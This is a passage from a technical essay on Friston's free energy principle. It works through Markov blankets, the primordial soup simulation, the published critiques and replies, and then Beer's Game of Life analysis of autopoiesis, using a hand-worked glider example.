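Friston generalises this correspondence. For each blanket state there is a most likely internal state, $\boldsymbol{\mu}(b)$, and a most likely external state, $\boldsymbol{\eta}(b)$. For bell curves these are also the averages. He introduces a map $\sigma$ from one to the other:

$$\sigma(\boldsymbol{\mu}(b)) = \boldsymbol{\eta}(b)$$

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) constructs the map in two steps, from an average internal state back to a blanket state that produces it, then to the average external state for that blanket state. In the example, an average internal value of 1 leads back to $b = 2$ and then to an average external value of 1, so $\sigma$ leaves every number unchanged. The construction works only if blanket states that share an average internal state also share an average external one. If the internal variable did not depend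 on the blanket, its average would be zero for every $b$, and it would carry no information about the outside.

Each average internal state now determines a probability density over external states, $q_\mu(\eta)$, centred on $\sigma(\mu)$. Friston calls this density a belief in the statistical sense, meaning an assignment of probabilities rather than a thought. In the example, $q_\mu(\eta)$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance 1/2. The correct density is the posterior, $p(\eta\mid b)$, which is the density of external states given the blanket.

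The variational free energy of an internal state and a blanket state is

$$F(\mu,b) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\ln p(\eta,b)\right] - H[q_\mu]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over external states drawn from $q_\mu$, and $H[q_\mu] = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q_\mu(\eta)]$ is the entropy of $q_\mu$. Since $p(\eta,b) = p(\eta\mid b)\,p(b)$, this rearranges to

$$F(\mu,b) = \underbrace{-\ln p(b)}_{\text{surprisal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{q_\mu(\eta)}{p(\eta\mid b)}\right]}_{\text{divergence}}$$

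The divergence is zero when the belief and the posterior are identical and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal. A change in internal states can reduce free energy only by bringing the belief closer to the posterior, because surprisal depends only on blanket states. A change in active states can also reduce surprisal.

In the example, the surprisal of the blanket is $b^2/2 + 0.92$ and the divergence is $(\mu - b/2)^2$.

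| Blanket $b$ | Average external and internal value | Surprisal of $b$ | $F$ if $\mu$ is at its average | $F$ if $\mu = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 3.92 |

The flow of the internal variable is $b - 2\mu$, which is the downhill slope of $F$ with respect to $\mu$. The flow of the blanket variable, averaged over the external states, is $\mu - \tfrac32 b$, which is the downhill slope of $F$ with respect to $b$. We can therefore describe the internal variable as correcting a belief, and the blanket variable as moving towards less surprising values, without changing the equations of motion.

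Free energy is also the sum of *inaccuracy* and *complexity*, a division Friston uses when he discusses behaviour. Inaccuracy is how improbable the blanket state would be, on average, if the belief were true, and complexity is how far the belief departs from the overall distribution of external states. At $b = 2$ with $\mu$ at its average, the free energy of 2.92 nats consists of 2.22 nats of inaccuracy and 0.70 nats of complexity.

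The belief corresponds to the *average* internal state, not the momentary one. Someone who sees only that $\mu$ is 1 at some instant should expect an external value of 1/3, not 1, because much of the momentary value is noise. Friston accepts this in the 2019 monograph and says that an experimenter would have to average a system's responses to uncover what it represents. In 2013 he had assigned beliefs to momentary internal states and claimed that the divergence must vanish, but Biehl and colleagues later found a counterexample to that claim.

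The monograph also contains a simpler version in which $q$ is the correct posterior by definition. The divergence is then always zero, so free energy equals surprisal. Friston allows that one could read this as a mathematical "sleight of hand". The version with $\sigma$ is a more substantial claim, because the map might not exist.

In this example, exchanging the labels "external" and "internal" leaves the matrix unchanged, so the outside has beliefs about the inside in the same sense that the inside has beliefs about the outside. The system is also at equilibrium, because nothing circulates, and a film of it would look statistically the same run backwards. The description in terms of inference fits this system exactly, even though Kolchinsky and Wolpert would not count it as an autonomous agent.

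### The primordial soup

To show that blankets form without being designed, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 elements, which can be thought of as large molecules. Each has a position and a velocity in the plane, and three "electrochemical" variables that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. Elements less than one unit apart influence one another's electrochemical variables. They repel each other strongly at very close range, and otherwise attract if their electrochemical states are similar and repel if those states differ. Friction slows the elements, and a weak force pulls them all towards the centre. Friston also stopped a randomly chosen third of the elements from influencing the electrochemistry of others.

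He ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds in steps of 1/512 of a second. The elements typically flew apart, fell back and jostled one another until, after about 1,000 seconds, they settled into a cluster that kept moving. The statistics became stable for most parameter values, but for some, violent collisions prevented this.

Friston then looked for a blanket in a table of influences, $A$, which recorded which elements had come close enough to affect which others at any time in the last 256 seconds. From it he formed

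$$B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A$$

where $A^{T}$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The three terms link each element to those it influences, those that influence it, and those that share an influence on the same element. The main eigenvector of $B$ gives each element a score for how densely it connects with the rest. Friston took the eight highest scorers as internal and used $B$ to find their blanket, which left 82 external elements and therefore 38 in the blanket.

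The internal elements sat close together with the blanket around them. Within the blanket, the active elements lay beneath the sensory ones, an arrangement Friston likens to a cell's skeleton supporting its membrane. Some of this follows from the method, because influence depends on distance. The most densely connected elements are bound to be neighbours, surrounded by the elements they interact with. More interestingly, the elements that could not influence others all ended up at the edge of the soup, and none became internal in any of Friston's simulations.

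He found the blanket from influences but did not test whether the steady-state density had the required independence. Such a test is very hard. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) notes that the density for a simulation of self-copying chemical spots is a function of about two million variables.

Friston then tested whether the internal elements carried information about the external ones. He reduced the internal electrochemistry over the last 512 seconds to 32 main patterns and looked for the combination of patterns that best matched the movement of each external element. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which removes any real relationship but keeps the character of each series. Five of the 82 external elements gave a stronger match than any element did in the control. The element with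 the strongest match was the farthest from the internal group.

Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. That figure matches the probability of six or more successes in 82 independent tries, each with a 1 in 82 chance. For five or more it is 0.0034, which is still small, although elements that jostle one another are not really independent. The result supports a statistical link between inside and outside, at least for a few elements at the edge, but it is weaker evidence of anticipation. Friston observes that the internal fluctuations seem to begin before the external event they predict, but his patterns draw on internal activity up to 16 seconds before and after each moment. He also acknowledges that internal states might cause the external movements instead of predicting them.

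Finally, he stopped the internal, sensory or active elements from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry and followed the soup for another 512 seconds. The undamaged cluster kept its shape. When he damaged the active elements, the cluster quickly expelled them and sensory elements moved into the interior. When he damaged the sensory elements, they drifted away. When he damaged the internal elements, they broke up and passed out through the blanket. Friston regards this as a simple form of autopoiesis, or self-production. The experiment does show that the cluster's shape, unlike a rock's, depends on continuing activity.

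In 2019 Friston analysed a similar soup, whose blanket surrounded a rod-shaped group, and tried to find $\sigma$ itself. He averaged internal and external states over moments when the blanket was in similar states, found the internal and external patterns that correlated best, and fitted a curve from one to the other. The external pattern resembled a swirl of motion around the rod. Because the analysis selects the best-matching patterns, it can show that the interior tracks something outside, but not how much of the outside it tracks.

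### Persistence redescribed as inference

On this account, an agent is a thing that persists behind a Markov blanket. Its internal states can be read as beliefs, and its active states as acting on them. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* states the most general form of the claim, that any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". The phrase "can be construed" is essential because it makes the inference an interpretation of the dynamics, not part of them. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls the step from dynamics to inference "an additional variational interpretation".

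A person's body temperature, for example, is usually close to 37°C, so 37°C has low surprisal and 33°C has high surprisal. When the temperature falls, receptors signal cold (sensory states) and the muscles shiver (active states), which warms the body. In Friston's terms, the body expects to be at 37°C and acts to make the expected sensations more likely. But "expects" means only that the steady-state density is high at that temperature. Physiologists would still have to discover the receptors, nerves and muscles that keep the body near 37°C.

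The steady-state density can therefore be read both as a model, which specifies which sensory states go with which external causes, and as a set of preferences, which specifies the states the system will tend to return to. Friston says that an agent *is* a model of its world rather than having one, since no part of it needs to contain the density. He contrasts the agent with a statistician, who may choose a bad model. The model for a system behind a blanket is always correct, because it is just a summary of how the system and its surroundings behave.

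This makes it hard to derive a norm from the account. In the long run, a system at steady state must behave as its steady-state density describes, just as a planet must follow its orbit under gravity. It can briefly enter improbable states, which gives "going wrong" some meaning, but the standard is how often a state occurs, not whether it benefits the system. A Parkinson's tremor, for example, may be typical of the person who has it and so have low surprisal.

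Friston does distinguish between kinds of things. In 2013 he remarked that low entropy alone cannot be the mark of life, because a petrified stone has it too. Organisms, he said, move through many states and keep returning to a limited set of them. In 2019 he separated *inert* things, whose internal fluctuations average out and do not affect their movement, from *active* ones, whose internal states shape what they do. Some active things also take a long and varied route back to their steady state.

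For those, he introduces an *expected free energy*, which concerns the future and is the sum of risk (how far the predicted external states depart from the usual ones) and ambiguity (how uncertain the system's states would remain even if the external states were known). A system that ends up in states with low expected free energy looks as if it had planned to avoid danger and find things out. These distinctions bring the account closer to the ordinary idea of an agent, but they depend on differences of degree in the dynamics, not on the blanket.

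### Agents built to minimise free energy

Much of the work called "active inference" starts with an agent that the researcher has already defined. The researcher writes down the agent's model of the world and its preferences, programs it to minimise free energy, and sees how it behaves. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, built such agents from neural networks and compared them with standard learning algorithms. When balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over five runs of 2,000 attempts, his agent learned more slowly at first than one of the two standard algorithms but eventually did better than both. When landing a spacecraft, it did much worse than one of the standard algorithms.

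*On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* applies a similar approach to tissue growth. It starts with parts that already have blankets and prior beliefs, and examines how they could assemble into something with a blanket of its own. In the 2013 soup simulation, by contrast, Friston programmed forces and chemistry but no beliefs, and inferred the beliefs afterwards.

Biehl and colleagues say that their objections do not apply to models in which an agent is designed to minimise free energy, since these assume a free-energy-minimising agent instead of deriving one. By the same reasoning, the success of Millidge's agent at balancing a pole is evidence that its control method works, but it does not support the claim that whatever persists behind a Markov blanket is already minimising free energy.

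## Whether Markov blankets exist where needed and single out agents

Friston's derivation applies only to things that have a Markov blanket. A small example shows that two groups of variables can have no direct effect on each other and still lack a blanket between them, although Friston expected to find one wherever distance or a membrane prevents direct effects.

### A chain without a blanket

Suppose an external variable $\eta$ drives a blanket variable $b$, which drives an internal variable $\mu$, and nothing acts in the other direction. Each variable decays at rate 1 and receives its own independent noise of variance 2 ($\Gamma = 1$ in the earlier notation):

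$$\dot\eta = -\eta + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot b = \eta - b + \omega_b, \qquad \dot\mu = b - \mu + \omega_\mu$$

This chain is an invented illustration, not a model of a cell. At steady state its variances and covariances have stopped changing, which gives one equation for each of them. The covariance of $\eta$ and $b$, for instance, changes at a rate equal to the variance of $\eta$ minus twice the covariance, so it must settle at half that variance. Solving all six equations gives

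$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 & 1/4\\ 1/2 & 3/2 & 7/8\\ 1/4 & 7/8 & 15/8\end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in the order $\eta$, $b$, $\mu$. The covariance that remains between $\eta$ and $\mu$ once we know $b$ is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac78}{\tfrac32} = -\frac1{24}$$

A blanket would require this value to be zero. Although $b$ is the only route from outside to inside, its present value does not make $\eta$ and $\mu$ independent, because $\mu$ lags behind $b$. If we know $b$ and find that $\eta$ is high, then $b$ has probably been rising and was probably lower a moment ago. Since $\mu$ still reflects that earlier value, it is probably lower too. The toy cell avoided this problem only because its sugar, receptor and signal were each a single event with no history.

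The leftover dependence is slight here, but it grows quickly with the strength with which each variable drives the next.

| Strength of each link | Correlation of $\eta$ and $\mu$ | Correlation once $b$ is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | −0.000006 |
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.21 |

With weak links, $b$ is a blanket for most practical purposes. With strong ones it is not.

### The steps that need extra assumptions

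Biehl and colleagues traced part of the problem to a change in how Friston defined the blanket. In 2013 he defined it by which variables influence which, and in later work by conditional independence. Their first counterexample has one variable in each of the four groups. Every influence that Friston's 2013 pattern permits has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden influences are absent. The external and internal variables still have a correlation of 0.15 given the blanket. In the second counterexample, the permitted influences are −1/2 and the forbidden ones about −0.08. The direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, so the external and internal variables are independent given the blanket even though forbidden influences are present.

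Assuming both conditions together is not enough for the rest of the argument, because Friston's short form of the flow equations also requires that nothing circulate between the groups. Biehl and colleagues show that the sensory states then no longer act directly on the internal ones, nor the active states on the external ones. The four groups form a row (external, sensory, active, internal) in which each affects only its neighbours. Sensory states can therefore affect internal states only through active states, and Biehl and colleagues doubt that the names still fit.

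They also object to Friston's 2013 step from flow to correct belief, in which he argued that the system must have minimised the divergence between belief and posterior because that divergence has no slope. A quantity with no slope anywhere is constant, but the constant can be of any size, so a belief that was wrong by the same amount in all circumstances would also give a divergence with no slope.

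Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that neither condition implies the other and restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both. They also restore some circulation between internal and active states and between external and sensory states, but none between the two pairs. This lets sensory states affect internal states again and leaves room for systems such as the pacemaker circuits that drive breathing. They say the size of the divergence doesn't matter so long as it is the same everywhere, since only slopes affect the motion, but they concede that nothing guarantees this. They ultimately claim that a system at steady state can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

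Restricting the principle is legitimate, but someone then has to show that organisms fall within the restriction. The 2020 preprint of the reply gave a general reason to expect that they do, arguing that if no variable is acted on by all the others, each must be conditionally independent of at least one other. The chain above is a counterexample, because no variable in it is acted on by both of the others, yet its precision matrix has no zeros.

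The reply also relies on Friston's later view that beliefs belong to average internal states. Biehl and colleagues answered that this average is by definition a function of the blanket. In the three-variable example of the previous section it was $b/2$, so it can be calculated exactly from $b$ but only estimated from $\mu$. Even if every blanket were perfect, there would therefore be at least as much reason to attribute the belief to the blanket as to the interior.

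### How narrow the permitted class is

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often the principle's assumptions fail in linear systems with weak coupling, which a counterexample alone can't show. They reasoned that if the assumptions fail in the simplest systems, they are unlikely to hold in more complex ones.

They write each system as variables that decay at rate 1, plus a matrix $C$ of small influences, and expand the precision matrix in powers of $C$. Keeping only the first power, every system with Friston's pattern of influences has a blanket. With the second power included, the entry that links external and internal states is

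$$H_{\eta\mu} \approx -\frac{1}{4\Gamma}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}^{T} + C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}^{T}\right)$$

where $C_{\eta s}$ is the influence of sensory states on external ones, and so on. A term is non-zero when some blanket variable acts on both the outside and the inside. We may know that variable's present value, but its recent past has left traces on both sides, and the traces are correlated. An exact blanket thus requires that the terms vanish or happen to cancel. One exception at this level of approximation is a one-way ring, in which external states drive sensory ones, sensory drive internal, internal drive active and active drive external. The chain passes as well, since its leftover covariance depends on the fourth power of the coupling. Stronger coupling generally destroys the blanket in the ring. It survives when all influences are perfectly symmetric.

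The ban on circulation between groups is even harder to satisfy. Even to first order, it holds only if each influence from one group to another has an equal influence in the opposite direction. Such a system can be out of equilibrium only because of what happens within each group, not because of how organism and surroundings affect each other. This is hard to reconcile with the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and his co-authors require of an agent. The relaxed version in Friston's reply is less restrictive, but Aguilera and his co-authors could not see how it connects with minimising free energy.

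Their other main complaint is that the free-energy slope does not predict how beliefs change, and the earlier three-variable example shows why. When $b$ is 2, the average external and internal values are both 1, and the average flow of each is zero. The belief is correct, so the free-energy slope is zero. But $b$ is falling at an average rate of 2, and the most likely external and internal values are always $b/2$, so they fall at a rate of 1. The belief changes because the blanket changes, even though the average flow of the internal variable is zero.

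In a simulation with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, Aguilera and colleagues compared the most likely external state with a variable that followed the free-energy slope. Only the variable following the slope drifted away in a random walk. Friston and his co-authors can reply that they claim only an average tendency. The critics compare this to saying that organisms in a population maximise fitness on average, which does little to predict what one organism will do next.

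They also observe that the map $\sigma$ from average internal to average external states, which Friston interprets as internal states tracking external ones, doesn't need a blanket. In the chain, $b$ is not a blanket, but the map still exists. The average external value is $b/3$ and the average internal value is $7b/12$, so multiplying the second by 4/7 gives the first. In linear systems with one internal and one external variable, any third variable that correlates with both will provide such a map.

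### Histories, large systems and approximate blankets

Defenders conceded much of this. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the critics' derivations "largely correct" and agrees that the version of the principle based on momentary states is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths, or whole histories, will do better.

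Conditioning on histories does restore the separation in the chain. The internal variable depends only on the past of $b$ and its own noise, so once the whole past of $b$ is known, the external variable gives no further information about the internal one. Likewise, in any system with Friston's four-way pattern of influences and independent noise in each group, the complete histories of the sensory and active states separate inside from outside. But this separation relies on a record of everything that has happened at the boundary, rather than the state of a membrane at one moment. It also does not by itself establish that the inside is inferring anything.

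The alternative is to keep momentary states and look for conditions under which blankets appear. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive an exact one for linear systems, whose steady-state densities are bell curves. If the internal variable does not act on the external one, the two are conditionally independent only when

$$\sum_{i\neq\eta} Q_{\eta i}H_{i\mu} = 0$$

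where $Q$ describes the circulating flow and $H$ is the precision matrix. In the chain, the two terms of the sum are 24/109 and −20/109, which leaves 4/109.

Heins and Da Costa are in "general agreement" with the critics that coupling and blankets have no simple relationship, but they hope that blankets will be found in large systems. If the parts of a large system interact only with their neighbours, most entries of $Q$ and $H$ may be zero, and when two long lists of numbers are mostly zeros, the products of their matching entries are usually zero too. The assumption about $H$ is the weak point, because a zero in $H$ means a conditional independence, so assuming that $H$ is mostly zeros already assumes many of the independencies in question. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether this assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like. For nonlinear systems, they also require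 that the circulation linking two variables not depend on a third.

Friston and his co-workers had proposed a more general "sparse coupling conjecture" in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021). It holds, roughly, that sufficiently large systems with few direct links have blankets. Sakthivadivel offers a proof of a weakened form in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022). As the philosopher Maxwell Ramstead explains in *One person's modus ponens* (2022), the proof concerns "soft" blankets, which let some dependence through. Their blanket index, which is zero for a strict blanket, tends to zero as systems grow.

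Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, conclude that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". On their reading, the earlier critique shows only that blankets are rare in small systems, such as a few connected damped springs. Millidge co-authored both the critique and this reply.

Heins joined some of the critics to test nonlinear examples. Their paper, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022), returned to a pair of coupled Lorenz systems from *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*. Friston's group had found a blanket there after approximating the steady-state density by a bell curve. The new study estimated the density directly from ten million simulated runs and found that inside and outside still shared information once the blanket was known. The estimate is rough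 because those runs were spread over a grid of about 244 million cells, with 25 intervals for each of six variables. But the same procedure gave a value near zero for two uncoupled Lorenz systems, as it should.

Their second example is a network of six two-state units, small enough to calculate exactly instead of estimating. Its internal and external units have no direct links. When coupling is equal in both directions, the network settles to equilibrium and has a perfect blanket. The researchers then generated 10,000 versions with random, unequal couplings. The further a network was from equilibrium, the more information tended to leak past the blanket. Organisms are far from equilibrium, so the trend counts against the principle if it continues in larger systems. The researchers note that nobody has shown whether it does, and they call the idea that high dimensionality guarantees blankets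 "a speculation".

The theorem concerns a limit and the calculation only six units, so they do not contradict each other, and neither shows whether a cell has an approximate blanket. A cell's huge number of variables favours one, but the chain shows that strong links work against it. To apply the theorem to a cell, one would have to know how fast the index falls as size increases, and under which assumptions about coupling. One would also have to know how small the index must be for Friston's derivation to be a good approximation, and Ramstead gives no threshold.

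### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

Even if the statistical conditions for a Markov blanket are met, the blanket may not be a real boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in his work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Someone who wants to predict one variable in such a network needs to measure only its blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and contrast them with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their surroundings. They argue that writers on the free-energy principle treat the first kind as if it were the second, and that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not justify claims about Friston blankets without additional philosophical premises.

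In the toy cell, if sugar also enters by a second route and the modeller leaves that route out, the receptor is a Markov blanket in the model but not in the cell. Even in a correct model, a blanket can lie between two things inside the cell, as the receptor does between pigment and motor. A commenter on the forum post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* suggests that the useful notion is any variable that makes two groups independent, not only a set of nodes that cuts the network in two. Such a variable need not have a location, so this looser definition makes blankets even less suited to picking out an agent's boundary.

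Vicente Raja and colleagues make a related argument in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). In Ramstead's summary, they regard the free-energy principle as a modelling method that can describe any system with a blanket in its steady-state density as inferring the causes of its sensations. They then argue that the principle does not cover some interesting systems, because a system must have a blanket to be described this way and these have none. Their examples include things with unstable boundaries, such as candle flames.

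Ramstead accepts the logic but, relying on Sakthivadivel's proof, denies that interesting systems lack blankets. He suggests that softening the blanket may also help with flames. He adds that the definition isn't arbitrary, because in physics being a thing just means being separable to some degree from everything else. This argument supports linking blankets to things, but it does not show which of the many separable things are agents.

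In two of his other replies, Ramstead concedes more than he defends. Raja and colleagues object that the labels "internal" and "external" do not fit every case. Ramstead proposes reading them as "tracking" and "tracked", and notes that when a brain monitors the body's own organs, those organs count as external states. This is consistent, but it means that the partition depends on the modeller's interest, since the choice of variables can put the heart inside or outside the agent.

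Raja and colleagues also say that other methods would work equally well, such as the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the probabilities that fit what one knows and assume as little else as possible. Ramstead answers that this principle is mathematically equivalent to the free energy principle, which makes a free-energy model the optimal model "given our current knowledge about the system". Bruineberg and colleagues would call a model that is optimal in this sense a scientist's tool.

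A system can have many Markov blankets, so a definition of an agent needs a rule for choosing among them. In a row of ten atoms where each interacts only with its immediate neighbours, equally in both directions, the precision matrix has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal and next to it. Any unbroken block of atoms therefore has an exact blanket, consisting of its immediate neighbours in the row. Of the 55 possible blocks, 51 leave at least one atom outside both the block and its blanket, and the blanket condition holds equally for all of them. Albantakis's method would rank the candidates and choose the one with the highest score. Friston's definition contains no comparable rule, although in his simulated soup he chose the most densely connected elements as the interior.

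*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses this problem in practice. It notes that the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components, and that letting blankets move makes the problem harder. Instead of searching through them, its algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables with a blanket structure drive the data, assigns each observed element to one part of that structure, and looks for the assignment that fits best. A good fit is evidence that this division describes the system compactly. But because the algorithm always returns some blanket, its output can't be evidence that the blanket exists independently of the model.

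### Stones, thermostats and "strange" things

If nearly everything has a Markov blanket, then a stone has one and can also be described in terms of beliefs. A stronger case that blankets are ubiquitous therefore makes them less useful for identifying agents. The blog post *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* suggests counting a thing as an agent only if the flow of information through its blanket lies between a lower bound, which would exclude rocks, and an upper bound, which would exclude pure noise. This might work as a rough filter, but one would have to choose the bounds, presumably by looking at things already regarded as agents.

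Friston and his co-authors give a more principled answer in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023). They work with paths instead of momentary states and classify things, which they call particles, by how their parts affect one another. Friston's earlier division into inert and active things now depends, roughly, on whether a particle has active states. Some active particles are *strange*, meaning that their active states affect their internal states only through the senses. A strange particle's internal states can therefore be read as beliefs about its own actions as well as about the world, and Friston and his co-authors attribute the appearance of agency to this.

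This distinction is structural and can be tested on a stone. The stone's outermost layer of atoms exchanges heat with the air. The layer beneath exchanges heat with the outermost layer and the interior, but not with the air. These two layers meet the conditions for sensory and active states, in the same arrangement Friston describes for a cell's membrane and the filaments under it. So the stone is not obviously inert. It is not strange, however, because the second layer acts directly on the interior.

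| Case | Do its actions affect the interior only through the senses? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no |
| Animat without loops | yes | no |
| Bacterium | not strictly | yes |

A thermostat passes the Markov blanket test. Its switch turns on a heater, which warms the room, and the change in temperature affects the switch only through the thermometer. The loop-free animat from Albantakis's experiments passes for the same reason, although Albantakis denies that such an animat is an agent. Its motors send nothing back to its hidden elements, and it registers its own movement only through its sensors.

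The bacterium is a difficult case because whether it is strange depends on how detailed the model is. A signalling protein reverses the bacterium's swimming motor by binding to it, and a bound molecule can no longer drift about the interior. In a model that includes individual molecules, the motor therefore acts directly on the internal states, so the bacterium is not strange, but it is strange in a coarser model that ignores binding. Physical contact usually affects both things involved, so similar problems are likely in any sufficiently detailed model.

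Strangeness therefore picks out a kind of control in which a system must sense the results of its actions to find out what it has done. This separates many animals from stones, but it has no bearing on whether a system keeps itself in existence. A thermostat that an engineer repairs once a year can have the same pattern of influences between heater, thermometer and switch as one that rebuilds its own worn parts, so the classification would group them together.

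## Beer's account of autopoiesis: a closed network of processes with its own boundary

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living systems are the ones that make their own parts. They called this self-production *autopoiesis*, from the Greek words for "self" and "production". A thermostat controls the temperature of a room but is not autopoietic, because it makes none of its own parts. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, later applied their definition to patterns in the Game of Life, where one can list every process that keeps a pattern going.

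Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists usually define life by its materials or by a list of characteristics, such as metabolism, growth and evolution. Maturana and Varela defined it by how its parts work together. They left out reproduction because an individual has to exist before it can reproduce, as Gaul (2025) explains in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis Beer supervised.

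### Two conditions and a first simulation

Maturana and Varela describe an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to keep regenerating the network, and they make it a distinct unit in space. In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), Beer splits this into two conditions, which Turney quotes in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020). The *closure condition* is that the network produces the components whose interactions keep it going. The *boundary condition* is that the network generates and maintains the system's spatial boundary with its background, and that this boundary is central to making the processes possible.

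A living cell meets both conditions. Its chemical reactions make enzymes, which speed up the reactions enough for them to continue. Other reactions make the lipids of the membrane. If the membrane burst, the molecules inside would diffuse away and the reactions would stop, including the ones that make lipids. The cell's individual molecules are replaced over time, but the relations among the reactions persist. Maturana and Varela call these relations the cell's *organisation*, and the particular molecules and their arrangement at any moment its *structure*.

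Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published the first simulation of autopoiesis in 1974. In it, each square of a two-dimensional grid is empty or holds one of three kinds of particle: substrate, catalyst or link. The catalyst turns nearby substrate into links, which bond into chains. A chain can close around the catalyst to form a membrane. Links sometimes decay, but the catalyst keeps making new ones, which can fill the gaps. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) presents a simulation in which a long chain of links also wraps around a catalyst and closes on itself.

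These simulations show a boundary forming, but they don't settle what the definition means. Gaul objects that researchers who build such spatial models specify the chemistry but never the network of processes that makes up the individual. So people still disagree about whether the boundary has to be a physical barrier, whether the system can extend beyond it, and whether the network has to produce every component it uses. They may disagree only because they have different ideas of what a process is. Gaul adds that the original wording allows trivial cases in which no process really depends on any other.

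In the early 1990s, Barry McMullin raised the problem for the Game of Life by asking readers of The Observer, an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, to identify the structure, organisation and boundary of three of the game's simplest patterns. Beer later analysed the same three patterns.

### The Game of Life as physics and chemistry

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, that all update at once. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

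McMullin's three patterns were the block, the blinker and the glider. A *block* is a two-by-two square of on cells that never changes. A *blinker* is a row of three on cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. A *glider* has five on cells and recreates itself one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

Beer treats Conway's rule as the physics of a small universe and builds a chemistry on it, with on cells and off cells as two kinds of component. A *process* has a cell and its eight neighbours as inputs and the middle cell's next state as its product. Processes fall into four classes.

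| Middle cell now | Middle cell next | Class of process |
|---|---|---|
| off | on | production |
| on | off | destruction |
| on | on | maintenance of an on cell |
| off | off | maintenance of an off cell |

One process *enables* another if its product is among the other's nine inputs at the next step. Beer followed these links for a glider in an otherwise empty universe to obtain the network of processes that makes up the glider. To do this, he had to decide which cells belong to the glider, and he includes the five on cells and every off cell that touches one of them. He has treated those off cells as the glider's boundary since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

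### A glider worked by hand

The diagram shows one step of a glider moving down and to the right. A `#` marks an on cell, an `o` marks an off cell that belongs to the glider, and a dot marks a cell outside it.

```
             before           after
column     1 2 3 4 5        1 2 3 4 5
row 1      . o o o .        . . . . .
row 2      . o # o o        o o o o o
row 3      o o o # o        o # o # o
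row 4      o # # # o        o o # # o
row 5      o o o o o        . o # o o
row 6      . . . . .        . o o o .
```

The glider has 5 on cells and 17 off cells both before and after the step. Each of the 22 cells is the centre of one process, and the table lists eight of these processes.

| Cell (row, column) | Now | On neighbours | Next | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | off | 3 | on | production |
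| (5,3) | off | 3 | on | production |
| (2,3) | on | 1 | off | destruction |
| (4,2) | on | 1 | off | destruction |
| (3,4) | on | 3 | on | maintenance of an on cell |
| (4,3) | on | 3 | on | maintenance of an on cell |
| (4,4) | on | 2 | on | maintenance of an on cell |
| (3,3) | off | 5 | off | maintenance of an off cell |

The other 14 processes also maintain off cells.

In the following step, cell (4,2) turns on again. That process has nine inputs, and the previous step produced them as follows.

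| Input cells | State | Process that produced them |
|---|---|---|
| (3,2), (5,3) | on | production |
| (4,3) | on | maintenance of an on cell |
| (4,2) | off | destruction |
| (3,1), (3,3), (4,1), (5,1), (5,2) | off | maintenance of an off cell |

The glider's own processes produce all nine inputs. If either production process had failed, cell (4,2) would have had only two neighbours that were on and would have stayed off.

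To check closure, one continues in this way for four steps, until the glider returns to its first arrangement. Each step has 22 processes, so the loop contains 88. Each process takes at least one input from a process in the step before, and the last step leads back to the first.

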